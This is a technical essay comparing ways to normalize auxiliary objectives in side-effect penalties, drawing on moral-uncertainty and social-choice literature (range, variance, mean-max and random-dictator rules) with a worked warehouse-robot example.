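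The principle's main attraction is that no theory can dominate a decision merely because its numbers are enormous. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* describes someone who is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism but has 0.0001 per cent credence in a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories put the same value on saving a life, that 0.0001 per cent is enough to rule out lying even to save billions. Under Lockhart's principle, if the only choice is between telling the lie and letting people die, lying scores 0.999999 and honesty scores 0.000001. Range normalization similarly keeps any one auxiliary objective from dominating a side-effect penalty, since none can contribute more than 1, however large its rewards.

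Critics have asked why the extremes should set the scale. Andrew Sepielli suggested that one might as well equalize the mean and the maximum across theories. Others object that the rule gives too much power to theories that sort all options into two levels. Critics also object that Lockhart's principle makes every situation equally important to every theory, when a choice between lying and telling the truth may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. One remedy is to fix each theory's scale across all the situations a decision-maker might face.

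This last objection is more serious for a penalty than for a choice among moral theories, because a penalty's overall size matters too. Suppose the robot is in a state where the most battery energy it can use is one watt-hour. Using it makes the energy objective contribute 1 to the penalty, the same as draining the whole battery in a state where that is the worst option, so no single λ suits both states. A designer who wants small impacts to add little to the penalty has to take the range over more than the currently available actions.

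### Relative utilitarianism and its axioms

Social choice theory provides the most rigorous case for equal ranges. Harsanyi showed that if individuals and society all rank lotteries consistently, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. His theorem does not determine the weights. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that the only way to satisfy a weakened version of Arrow's axioms is to scale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and add them up.

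Dhillon and Mertens mainly weakened Arrow's axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow required society's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two, which excludes how strongly people feel. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives an example with two people. One option is worth 1 to the first person and 0 to the second, another is worth 0 and 1, and a compromise is worth α to both. Under Arrow's axiom, society must rank the three options in the same way for every α between 0 and 1. But it seems reasonable to put the compromise first if α is 0.99 and last if α is 0.01. Dhillon and Mertens open with a quotation that makes a similar point, that we can judge whose preference between two options is stronger only by comparing those options with others.

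Apart from consistent preferences over lotteries, their main axioms are these:

- An option is redundant if there is a lottery over the other options that everyone finds exactly as good. Society's ranking of the other options must not depend on people's preferences about redundant ones.
- Swapping people's preferences among them leaves society's ranking unchanged (anonymity).
- Society's preferences respond positively to those of its members, in a weak sense (monotonicity).
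- Slight changes in people's preferences do not make society's ranking jump (continuity). This axiom needs an intricate formulation, because a simpler one would contradict the others.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler proof that shows more clearly where the range comes from. In place of monotonicity and continuity, they assume that society respects unanimity and that the trade-off between two people depends only on those two people's preferences. Each person's weight, applied to utilities on a zero-one scale, then depends only on that person's own preferences. Suppose Alice ranks option b between a and c, and nobody else cares which of them happens. Option b is redundant, because some lottery between a and c is just as good for everyone. If Alice changes her mind about how good b is but still ranks it between a and c, her weight must stay the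 same. A series of such changes, one option at a time, can turn any set of preferences into any other, so Alice's weight must be the same whatever she prefers. Anonymity then gives everyone an equal weight.

At every step, one of Alice's best options and one of her worst stay where they are, so her range doesn't change, but her variance usually does. Someone who accepts the axiom about redundant options therefore has a reason to prefer range normalization to variance normalization, which scales each objective by how widely its values are spread.

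Börgers and Choo also found a mistake in Dhillon and Mertens's article, which asserts in passing that monotonicity makes each person's weight independent of other people's preferences. An example two pages later in the same article refutes this, but Börgers and Choo do not dispute the theorem itself. They also found errors in both the statement and the proof of the main result of a related paper, Dhillon's (1995) *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, as published in 1998. That paper avoids assuming continuity by requiring society to respect agreement between groups as well as individuals. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, still say it is an open question whether Dhillon's axiomatization is correct.

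Börgers and Choo's repaired theorem requires at least three people, no two with the same preferences, and more than six times as many options as people. A penalty with 30 auxiliary objectives in place of people would therefore need at least 181 options. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, allow identical and opposite preferences and require only 2n + 4 options for n people, or 64 for 30 objectives. They also show that with fewer than 2n + 1 options, other rules satisfy the same axioms.

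Peitler and Schlag also noticed that Arrow had assumed menu independence without stating it. Menu independence means that removing some of the available options must not change how society ranks the rest. Weakening this assumption leads to a range taken over the currently available options, while weakening independence of irrelevant alternatives leads to a range over all possible options, available or not.

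The outcomes that the range covers can determine which policy wins, as an example they take from Pearce shows. Four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each under one policy and 1,000 each under another. A fifth child has a fatal illness that only the second policy would cure. If the range covers just these two policies, a difference of one toy spans each healthy child's entire scale, and the first policy wins by four to one. If the range also covers possible outcomes in which one of the healthy children dies, one toy is a tiny part of the scale, and the second policy wins. The same problem affects a penalty. When the agent can choose only between one action and the no-op, every objective that the action affects contributes exactly 1, so the penalty just counts the affected objectives.

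Taking the range over all possible options can still lead to surprising results. In another of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a seller with no production costs charges students $20 and adults $35. If the government banned separate prices, everyone would pay $30. The students' surplus (what the goods are worth to them beyond what they pay) would fall from $10,000 to $2,500, while the adults' would rise from $61,250 to $80,000, so the ban would increase the total in dollars. But as a fraction of each group's surplus at a price of zero, the students' surplus would fall from 0.25 to about 0.06 and the adults' would rise from 0.25 to about 0.33. On this scale, the ban is the worse option if there are equally many students and adults.

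The equal scaling in these theorems comes from their axioms, not from a finding that everyone has the same amount at stake. Karni and Weymark derive the rule from an axiom about cases where two people disagree about two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent. If the two people's preferences are equally strong on a zero-one scale, society must be indifferent too. They acknowledge that measuring strength this way is a normative judgment, and that it treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if they don't. Dhillon attributes the comparability mainly to anonymity, because that axiom rules out scaling people differently.

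Anonymity is reasonable for Turner and colleagues' randomly generated objectives but harder to defend for objectives about aisles, batteries and glass. A designer could choose weights for the normalized objectives, but would then have to make the comparisons the rule was meant to avoid.

The theorems also concern signed values, though this makes no difference for the robot. If we add up the zero-one values, the no-op scores 3 and each route scores 3 minus its penalty, so a smaller penalty means a larger sum. But if an action raised the attainable value of every objective, the unanimity axiom would require society to prefer it to the no-op, whereas the penalty would count against it. Equal ranges also don't guarantee equal influence on the penalty. An objective can contribute up to 1 if its no-op value is its best or worst value, but at most one half if its no-op value is halfway between them.

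### Duplicate options and indistinguishable worlds

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay based on work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, Stuart Armstrong compares how five normalizations behave when irrelevant details change. He considers an agent that is unsure which utility function is its own. Each normalization rescales a utility function so that one feature of the function's values across the agent's policies equals 1.

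| Normalization | What it sets to 1 | Same scale for an objective and its negation | Unaffected by duplicate options | Merges indistinguishable worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max (range) | Best minus worst | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean-max | Best minus average | No | No | Yes |
| Min-mean | Average minus worst | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Variance | Yes | No | No |
| Mean difference | Average gap between two randomly chosen options | Yes | No | No |

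Negating an objective swaps its best and worst options. The range stays the same, but the distance from the average to the best usually changes. The robot's aisle values average 8.25, which is 1.75 below the best and 4.25 above the worst. Mean-max would therefore give aisle access about 2.4 times the weight of its negation. This would be odd in a penalty, because an objective and its negation always change by the same absolute amount.

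Suppose the designer accidentally lists the detour twice. Energy's best and worst values are still 900 and 800, so its range is still 100. But its average falls from 871.25 to 857, and its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) rises from 41.3 to 46.6. Under variance normalization, the detour's energy penalty drops from 2.42 to 2.14, although nothing in the warehouse has changed. Real agents often have several commands with the same effect, so this could easily happen. A designer who recognizes the copies can fix the problem by giving each one half the weight of an ordinary option when calculating the average and variance, but with range normalization the designer doesn't need to recognize them.

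Worlds are indistinguishable, in Armstrong's sense, if they differ only in details that don't affect any objective, such as the colour of the ink on a document. Suppose the robot is equally likely to find the warehouse crowded or empty, and will learn which before it acts. Its choices affect only aisle access if the warehouse is crowded, and only energy if it is empty. Each objective's values have a range of r and a variance of σ² in the case where the robot's choices affect it. Since each case has a probability of one half, both objectives have an overall range of r/2 and an overall variance of σ²/4, so every normalization in the table that uses either figure gives them equal weight.

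Now suppose that when the warehouse is empty, the delivery note is equally likely to be in blue or black ink. The robot sees the note before it moves, so a policy can specify a different route for each colour. The best policy for energy takes the best route for both colours. Its expected value is the average of two identical maxima, so the maximum is unchanged, as are the minimum and the mean. The variance falls to σ²/16 + σ²/16 = σ²/8, half its former value, because most policies now combine a good choice for one colour with a worse choice for the other, and these partly cancel out. Because of the ink colour, variance normalization would give energy about 41 per cent more weight than aisle access.

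Armstrong considers this a serious worry, because it means that one cannot analyse only the relevant facts and ignore the rest. It matters less if the designer calculates the spread over a few immediate actions instead of whole policies. Armstrong calls min-max the "dumbest" of the normalizations but finds that it has the best formal properties. He still prefers mean-max, because it is unclear why the worst possible outcome should matter. All five normalizations are vulnerable to exaggeration and can be influenced by adding options that are never chosen.

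Range normalization can also take a lot of computation. One commenter on Armstrong's essay notes that an agent often cannot evaluate every possible policy, and that variance is probably the easiest quantity to estimate from a sample. A random sample is likely to miss both the best and the worst policy. If the range covers only a few actions, an agent that has learned Qᵢ(s, a) for each of them can calculate the range directly from those values. If the range covers all policies, the agent already learns the maximum when it estimates attainable values, but to find the minimum it would also have to learn how to do as badly as possible at every objective, which would roughly double the training.

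## The case for giving every objective the same spread

Range normalization uses only an objective's best and worst values. An objective whose values are all at one extreme or the other gets the same scale as one whose values are nearly equal except in two unusual cases. Other rules scale each objective by the spread of its values across all the options. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that variance is the best measure of spread.

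### Three measures of spread

Suppose an objective has the values p₁, …, pₙ across n options, with mean m. The article introduces three rules:

- Variance normalization gives every objective the same variance, which is the average squared distance of its values from their mean: σ² = (1/n) Σⱼ (pⱼ − m)². In practice one divides by the standard deviation σ, which is in the objective's own units.
- Median-deviation normalization gives every objective the same average absolute distance between its values and their median.
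- Mean-difference normalization gives every objective the same average absolute difference between two options.

Like range normalization, all three are unaffected by a change in an objective's unit or zero point. Under variance normalization, the warehouse robot's penalty for pushing a crate is 6/2.49 + 10/41.3 = 2.65, where 2.49 and 41.3 are the standard deviations for aisle access and energy.

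| Rule | Aisle divisor | Energy divisor (Wh) | Glass divisor | Detour | Push a crate | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 6 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.217 |
| Standard deviation | 2.49 | 41.3 | 0.433 | 2.42 | 2.65 | 2.83 |
| Median deviation | 1.75 | 26.25 | 0.25 | 3.81 | 3.81 | 4.76 |
| Mean difference | 3.17 | 50.8 | 0.5 | 1.97 | 2.09 | 2.41 |

The penalties differ in size from row to row, but adjusting λ can correct for that. What matters is the relative weight of the objectives, which is nearly the same under every rule. One aisle is worth between 15 and 16.7 watt-hours, and one crate of glass is worth between 95 and 105. The rankings differ only in that the median-deviation rule ties the detour with the pushed crate. Four options are too few to distinguish the rules, so the case for variance has to be made by argument.

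### What equal say asks for

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord judge normalizations by the principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence on the decision. They illustrate it with average and total utilitarianism. If we scale the two theories to agree about worlds containing one person, then in a world of billions the stakes are enormous for total utilitarianism and tiny for average utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism therefore determines almost every decision, even for someone who thinks it is probably false. If we instead make the theories agree about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines almost all decisions, so neither scale gives the theories equal say.

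One objection to giving theories equal say is that we owe fairness to people, and we don't wrong Kantianism by letting it lose. If a theory implies that little is at stake, we should presumably represent it that way. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare, so *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) defends the principle only for theories that cannot be compared. If there is no fact about which theory has the higher stakes, equal say cannot misrepresent it.

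Their example of such a pair is utilitarianism and prioritarianism, a view that gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both views may agree that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, but this shared judgment does not determine a shared unit. Suppose utilitarianism values a life at its length in years, prioritarianism values it at the square root of that length, and a drug gives someone nine more years. The utilitarian benefit is 9 whatever the person's age. The prioritarian benefit is √25 − √16 = 1 if the person is 16 and about 0.54 if the person is 64, so the exchange rate is 1 to 9 in the first case and about 1 to 17 in the second.

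The restriction makes sense for auxiliary objectives too: equal say is for those whose exchange rates the designer does not know.

### Say as distance from indifference

A theory that rates all options equally never affects a decision. The article's first argument measures a theory's influence by how far its values are from those of such a uniform theory. Under this argument, every theory can differ from the uniform one by the same total amount.

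With two options, we can plot each theory as a point whose coordinates are its values for those options. The uniform theories, for which the two values are equal, lie on the diagonal. The article's three examples are at (−4, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 1), so their distances from the diagonal are 3.54, 0.71 and 2.12. To give the theories equal say, we must scale each one until all three distances match.

The proof for n options is short. The squared distance from a theory p to a uniform theory that gives every option the value a is Σⱼ (pⱼ − a)². This is smallest when a is the mean m, so the distance to the nearest uniform theory is

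√(Σⱼ (pⱼ − m)²) = √n × σ

All the theories concern the same n options, so √n is a common factor. Equal distances therefore mean equal standard deviations and equal variances.

The article's appendix calls this distance "just the standard deviation", but it is proportional to the standard deviation, larger by a factor of √n. In the two-option example, the standard deviations are 2.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and each distance is √2 times as large. One of the article's footnotes defines variance as a sum of squares instead of an average, which would remove the discrepancy, but that is not the usual definition. The error is harmless when the number of options is fixed, but averaging such distances over many states would give extra weight to the states with more actions.

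The result depends on how we define distance, and the appendix works out two alternatives. The first adds up the absolute differences, Σⱼ |pⱼ − a|. This sum is smallest when a is the median, where it equals n times the median deviation. The second takes only the largest difference, which is smallest when a is halfway between the best and worst values, where it equals half the range. For the robot's energy objective, the Euclidean distance is 82.6 watt-hours, the sum of absolute differences is 105 and the largest difference is 50. Equal say can therefore support variance, median-deviation or range normalization, depending on the distance chosen.

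The choice of distance determines how much credit it takes to move several options at once. Starting from a uniform theory, moving two options by one unit each uses 2 units of credit if we add the differences, √2 if we use Euclidean distance, and 1 if we count only the largest difference. In the last case, once one option has moved, moving all the others just as far uses no more credit. This explains the complaint that range normalization favours theories with only two levels.

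MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord favour Euclidean distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they concede that it is "not obviously correct". Their reason is rather weak, because each axis here stands for an option, unlike in physical space, where rotating the axes makes no difference. A direction halfway between "take the detour" and "push a crate" has no special meaning that a rule ought to reflect. The natural symmetry is that relabelling the options should change nothing, and all three distances satisfy that. The book presents only the Euclidean version and calls variance the unique rule that gives equal say, a stronger claim than the article's own appendix supports. The argument does exclude the rules based on the gap between the mean and the best or worst option, because they do not correspond to any of these distances.

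### Say as the power to change a decision

The second argument starts from voting power, the probability that one person's vote decides an election if all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. A theory has a credence instead of a single vote, so the article's question is what happens when we add a very small amount of credence, p, to a theory T.

Suppose option B is slightly ahead of option A in total value according to all the other theories, weighted by credence, but T rates A higher than B. A small extra credence p in T moves A into the lead if B's margin is smaller than about p × (T(A) − T(B)). When p is small, the probability that the margin falls in this range is proportional to the width of the range. The probability that T changes which of the two leads is therefore proportional to |T(A) − T(B)|. Cases where three options are almost level are rare enough to ignore. Adding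 up all the pairs shows that two theories have the same chance of being decisive when they have the same mean difference, so this version of equal say leads to mean-difference normalization.

But changing the outcome matters more in some decisions than in others. For a utilitarian, deciding whether someone gets pricked with a pin matters far less than deciding whether a million people die. The article therefore multiplies the probability of changing the outcome by the resulting improvement, as measured by T. Both factors are proportional to the difference between A and B, so the product is proportional to (T(A) − T(B))². The average squared difference between two randomly chosen options is twice the variance, so equal expected gains from influence require equal variances.

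On the robot's energy objective, the no-op differs from the detour by 100 watt-hours and from the shortcut by 5. A little extra weight on energy is 20 times as likely to change the choice between the no-op and the detour as the choice between the no-op and the shortcut, and the expected gain is 400 times as large.

A gain has to be measured in some unit, which seems to bring back the original problem. The article's solution is to measure the gain on the same normalized scale used to make the decision. Variance normalization is the only rule that equalizes expected gains under this condition.

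The proof relies on two prior distributions, one over the decisions that might come up and one over the normalized values that theories might assign. It makes five assumptions about them:

- The distribution of theories' values is smooth. If the other theories might be exactly tied, a speck of extra credence could settle the matter, and the probability would no longer be proportional to p.
- The chance of changing the outcome, per unit of extra credence, stays below a ceiling that has a finite average across decisions.
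- Swapping the labels of the options changes no probabilities, so no option starts out as the favourite.
- Almost every combination of values has some probability density.
- Whether one option is available does not depend on which others are.

These assumptions describe someone who knows nothing about what the other theories recommend. Anyone who knows that most moral theories condemn lying violates the third assumption. This is not a serious flaw in a definition of fairness, since ordinary measures of voting power also leave out what we know about the voters. But theories with equal say in this sense may not have equal influence over the decisions someone actually faces.

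MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively conclude that variance is the best choice, because it is the only rule that both arguments can support. The second argument gives stronger support than the first because it explains where the squares come from, with one factor for the chance of influence and another for its worth, whereas the first gets them from the choice of distance. MacAskill and colleagues also find the second more compelling, and they trace both results to an earlier manuscript by Cotton-Barratt.

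### Variance normalization in machine learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) apply the rule to a learning agent's Q-values. For each moral theory i, they calculate the variance of Qᵢ(s, a) across the actions in a state, average it over the states the agent encounters, and divide the theory's values by the square root of the result. The agent then takes the action with the highest credence-weighted sum of these scaled values.

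A third derivation of the rule gives each theory the same budget of votes, where a vote of size v for or against an action uses v² of the budget. The votes have to represent the theory's preferences, so they must take the form (Qᵢ(s, a) − β)/α. The β that uses the least budget is the mean Q-value in that state. The theory has the most influence when α is as small as the budget allows, which makes α the square root of the average variance. The derivation assumes that the sequence of states is fixed in advance. It resembles the distance argument because a budget of squared votes limits Euclidean distance from indifference. If a vote used |v| of the budget instead, the same steps would give the median-deviation rule.

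Their experiments used small gridworld versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one. Under utilitarianism, an action's value depended on the number of people harmed. Under deontology, which in this set-up condemns only harm the agent causes, diverting the trolley had a value of −1, or −10 in a "boosted" version that represents the same preferences. With five people on the track, an agent that adds up credence-weighted values will divert the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 20 per cent. With the boosted numbers, the threshold rises to 71 per cent. Under variance normalization, the boost made no difference to the agent's choices. In a version with three options, variance normalization also picked a compromise that was not the top choice under either theory, provided the two credences were fairly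 close. But adding a disastrous action that was never the best option under either theory changed the agent's behaviour.

The Q-values in Ecoffet and Lehman's method estimate how well a theory will fare if the agent keeps following its compromise policy, whereas an attainable value assumes that the agent goes on to pursue one objective alone. The variances in their method therefore depend on the policy, which in turn depends on the variances, and they describe an environment in which the two never stabilize. For a penalty, the variance within a given state is fixed, because what the robot could achieve for the battery if it tried does not depend on what it will actually do. Only an average over visited states would shift as the policy changed.

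Developers of language models now use a similar rule when they train on several rewards at once. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The training program adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. All the rewards therefore share one divisor, and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that the reward with the largest scale can dominate it. *GDPO* (2026) instead divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding them.

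In an example with two answers per group, the better answer earns one more reward than the other in the first group and two more in the second. GRPO scores both pairs at −0.71 and 0.71, so the model learns no more from the larger difference. Normalizing each reward separately gives the second pair −1.41 and 1.41. Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation also gives the two pairs different scores, but it did not improve training.

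Objectives can still have unequal influence after each is normalized separately. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that rewards which tend to rise and fall together reinforce each other in the sum, even when each has the same variance. If the robot's designer replaced the aisle objective with ten objectives that all respond to the same blocked aisles, the penalty would give blocked aisles more weight than the glass, even with every objective normalized.

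### Which arguments carry over to a penalty

The distance argument carries over easily because it concerns only the size of a function, not how its values are used afterwards. An auxiliary objective whose attainable value is the same whatever the agent does adds nothing to the penalty, just as a uniform theory adds nothing to a decision. It is therefore reasonable to measure an objective's size by its distance from such a constant objective.

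As with equal ranges, though, objectives of equal size can still contribute unequally to the penalties, depending on where the no-op's value lies. Suppose an agent has three options, and two objectives each take the values 0, 5 and 10 across them. The no-op gives 5 for the first objective, so the other two options change it by 5 each, a total of 10. The no-op gives 10 for the second, so the other two options change it by 5 and 10, a total of 15. Every rule in the table would give these objectives the same scale, but the second adds 50% more to the penalties.

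The voting-power argument does not yet cover side-effect penalties. It assumes that the agent maximizes a sum of signed values, whereas a penalty adds up absolute changes. The no-op also breaks the symmetry between options, since its penalty is always zero.

The proof can be adapted, although the adaptation is an inference from the article and not one of its results. Write dᵢ(a) for the absolute change |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|, and add a little weight p to objective i. The score of action a falls by p × dᵢ(a), while the score of the no-op stays the same. The agent switches from a to doing nothing if a's lead was smaller than that. By the earlier reasoning, the probability of this is proportional to dᵢ(a). Two objectives are then equally likely to stop the agent if they have the same average absolute change from the no-op:

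Dᵢ(s) = (1/n) Σₐ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Another, simpler reason to divide each objective's changes by Dᵢ(s) is that every objective then contributes the same amount to the penalty on average across the options. The two objectives in the example above would therefore contribute equally on average.

For the robot, the average changes are 1.75 aisles, 28.75 watt-hours and 0.25 crates of glass. The penalties are 3.48 for the detour, 3.78 for pushing a crate and 4.75 for the shortcut, so the robot still takes the detour. The rule resembles median-deviation normalization but measures distance from the no-op instead of the median. For aisle access and glass, the no-op's value is a median, so the two rules give the same divisor. The divisors differ only for energy, because doing nothing keeps more charge than any other option, and this difference breaks the tie between the detour and the pushed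 crate.

The adaptation's weak point is its assumption that every action is equally likely to be nearly tied with the no-op before objective i is counted. This replaces the article's assumption that no option starts as the favourite. In practice, the task reward puts some actions well ahead of the no-op and others well behind, and an objective can change the decision only when the two are close.

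It also covers only choices between acting and doing nothing. When the agent chooses between two actions A and B, an objective's influence depends on |dᵢ(A) − dᵢ(B)|. In the robot example, equalizing the average of this difference over all pairs gives the same divisors as the mean-difference rule, because the no-op is at least as good as every route for all three objectives. In general the divisors would differ. For example, an objective that rises by 5 under A and falls by 5 under B has no influence on the choice between them, even though its values under A and B differ by 10.

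The article's preferred version, based on expected gains, is harder to apply to a side-effect penalty. If an objective's share of the penalty blocks an action that would have raised its attainable value, its influence brings no gain in the ordinary sense. A gain could instead be defined as keeping an objective's attainable value unchanged. The same reasoning then leads to equalizing the average squared change from the no-op, which is the variance plus the squared distance between the mean and the no-op's value. The robot's penalties become 1.99, 2.17 and 2.43, in the same order as before. Average absolute change seems more natural than average squared change for a penalty that adds up absolute changes, but the goal of equal influence is not enough to decide between the two.

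### Gustafsson's objection

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalization can recommend a plan that is worse according to every theory one takes seriously. The problem arises if we recalculate the variance for each decision. When there are only two options, variance normalization makes the gap between them equally large on every theory, so the agent follows the more credible theory, even if little is at stake according to that theory.

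Gustafsson imagines someone who has equal credence in two theories and is about to read an argument that will raise their credence in one of them to 60 per cent. If the argument favours the first theory, they will choose between a safe option worth 4 on both theories and an option worth 5 on the first and 1 on the second. If it favours the second theory, the 5 and the 1 are swapped. Variance normalization rejects the safe option in both cases.

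If the first theory is true, there is a 60 per cent chance that the argument will favour it, so the plan's expected value before reading the argument is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always choosing the safe option would give 4. The calculation for the second theory is the same, so the plan is worse whichever theory is true, and we can show this without comparing the two theories with each other. Range normalization has the same flaw, as does any rule based only on the options at hand, without comparisons between theories.

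A penalty can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the robot passes two junctions, and both routes at each junction earn the same task reward.

| Junction | Route | Aisles blocked | Glass crates broken | Penalty with variance normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Left | 6 | 0 | 2.29 |
| First | Right | 1 | 2 | 2.50 |
| Second | Left | 0 | 6 | 2.29 |
| Second | Right | 2 | 1 | 2.50 |

If the designer calculates the standard deviations separately at each junction, including the no-op, the robot goes left both times. It blocks six aisles and breaks six crates, when going right both times would have blocked and broken only three of each. The rule gives a broken crate more weight at the first junction, where few are at risk, than at the second, where many are. If the weight of a broken crate relative to a blocked aisle were fixed, the robot would go left at one junction at most.

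MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to calculate one spread for each objective over a wider set of options. That would avoid this problem, but Gustafsson objects to it too. If the set contains every option in the original plan, today's choice can depend on options that are no longer available. If it contains every possible option, the variance of an unbounded theory such as total utilitarianism may be undefined. Their article avoids an undefined variance by weighting options by the credences a person had before seeing any evidence. Gustafsson finds it implausible that the right choice now should depend on those credences, and cites Pivato's complaint that the weighting is ad hoc. Designers of a penalty can at least choose the weighting openly, and their discounted rewards are usually bounded, so the variance is defined.

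## The case for measuring each objective against a reference outcome

The robot's energy objective has a standard deviation of 41.3 watt-hours, but nobody has a reason to care about that particular amount of energy. In reference normalization, the designer chooses two outcomes whose difference does matter and scales the objectives so that the gap between those outcomes is the same size for every objective. The designer has to say which two outcomes they chose and why the gap should count equally for every objective.

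### From a random policy to the best one

Armstrong prefers mean-max, which measures each objective by the gap between the value of a random policy and the value of the best one. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* argues that the job of an agent with a single utility function is to move the outcome from random to best. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* also interprets the gap as the value an agent would gain by discovering its own utility function, since an agent that knew nothing about that function could only act at random.

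For the warehouse robot, the gaps are 1.75 aisles, 28.75 watt-hours and 0.25 crates of glass. The no-op is the best option for all three objectives, so these gaps equal the average changes from the no-op, and the robot again takes the detour.

In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong then extended the idea of payment to most of the other rules. Each rule becomes a game with two possible outcomes, in which a player can give up some utility to switch from one to the other. The unit is the most utility the player would give up.

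| Rule | Outcome the player pays to avoid | Outcome the player gets instead |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | A nemesis makes all the decisions | The player makes them |
| Mean-max | A random process makes them | The player makes them |
| Min-mean | A nemesis makes them | A random process makes them |
| Mean difference | The worse of two random outcomes | The better of the two |
| Mutual worth bargaining | A default option | The player makes all the decisions |

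Variance normalization does not fit because it depends on squared utilities.

One reader asked what it means to "pay utility", and another answered that the player accepts losses elsewhere in return for a better result in the decision at hand. This explains what each objective's gap measures, but it gives no independent reason to treat the gaps as equal. Mean-max sets the energy objective's gap of 28.75 watt-hours equal to the aisle objective's gap of 1.75 aisles.

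### Theories and their mirror images

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* rejects both mean-max and mean-min because they treat a theory and its mirror image differently. The paper calls a theory Top-Heavy if most options are close to the best and a few are terrible. The mirror image of such a theory is Bottom-Heavy, with most options close to the worst and a few that are superb. Mean-max favours Top-Heavy theories, and mean-min favours Bottom-Heavy ones.

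The difference can be very large. Suppose there are ten crates of glass and the robot has 100 options, one of which breaks a crate while the other 99 break none. The average is 9.99 intact crates, so the gap from average to best is 0.01, and under mean-max the broken crate adds 100 to the penalty. Suppose instead that one option recovers an eleventh crate and none breaks any. The average is then 10.01, the gap is 0.99, and the extra crate adds about 1.01. A rare loss thus counts 99 times as much as an equally rare gain of the same size. Under mean-min the ratio is reversed.

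MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord see no case for treating unlikely, extremely good outcomes differently from unlikely, extremely bad ones. Armstrong offers one, which is that the best outcome has a meaning the worst lacks because it is what an agent tries to bring about. He doesn't regard the gap between complete disaster and a random policy as meaningful.

That is a good reason to prefer mean-max to mean-min, but it doesn't justify the size of the effect. With 99 safe options out of 100, a random process protects the glass almost perfectly, and taking over from it would improve on it very little. Mean-max scales up this tiny improvement to equal everything an optimizer could do for the battery. A designer who mainly fears rare accidents may welcome this, since it makes the agent very careful with glass. But the extra care comes only from the number of harmless options on the list.

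### A random dictator

The random policy is also hard to define. Suppose an agent takes one action if it outputs a certain word, another if it outputs a longer word, and otherwise does nothing. Choosing outputs at random gives these three outcomes different probabilities from choosing among the outcomes at random. Or suppose one option leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none. A random policy could give the second option a probability of one half or one in twenty-one. A random policy also spends much of its time on things that no objective favours.

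Armstrong later replaced it with a random dictator. One objective, drawn at random, gets its way completely, and each objective is scaled by how much better its own best policy is than this lottery:

Scaleᵢ = (value of i's best policy for i) − (average value for i of every objective's best policy)

With a random-dictator lottery as the reference, where each objective has an equal chance of choosing the outcome, duplicate options no longer matter, and the reference never includes anything that every objective opposes. The final choice can still be a compromise, because the lottery is only used to set each objective's scale. Suppose ten objectives each give their own favourite option a value of 1, a shared second choice a value of u, and everything else 0. The lottery is worth 0.1 to each objective, so the gap between favourite and lottery is 0.9 for all ten, and their relative scale doesn't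 change. The second choice then totals 10u, against 1 for any favourite, so it wins if u is above 0.1.

Ties are a more serious difficulty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that the lottery isn't well defined if a theory ranks several options equally best and other theories disagree about those options. The warehouse robot has this problem. If the no-op is an option and wins ties, every dictator chooses it, every gap is zero, and the penalty is undefined. Suppose instead that the lottery covers only the three delivery routes, while the penalty still measures changes from the no-op. The detour then scores best on the aisle objective and the shortcut scores best on the energy objective, but the detour and pushing a crate tie for best on the glass objective.

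| | Glass objective picks the detour | Glass objective picks the push |
|---|---|---|
| Aisle gap | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| Energy gap (Wh) | 63.3 | 33.3 |
| Glass gap | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Penalty for the detour | 1.58 | 3.00 |
| Penalty for pushing a crate | 18.16 | 2.87 |
| Penalty for the shortcut | 6.08 | 3.58 |

A choice that does not affect the glass determines whether the robot takes the detour or blocks six aisles.

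The random dictator also counts popular objectives twice. Suppose someone has 90 per cent credence in one theory and 10 per cent in another, and each theory assigns a value of 1 to its own best option and 0 to the other's. The lottery's expected value is 0.9 under the first theory and 0.1 under the second, so their gaps are 0.1 and 0.9. Dividing credences by gaps gives 9 and 0.11, so the first theory has 81 times the weight of the second instead of 9 times. The same happens when several objectives nearly agree, such as ten objectives about the same aisles. They already count ten times in the sum, and because the lottery usually selects an option that scores well on them, their gaps shrink and their weights rise further. Armstrong considered changing the lottery's odds to correct for this, but the obvious changes make the result jump when a credence approaches zero or two objectives become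 identical.

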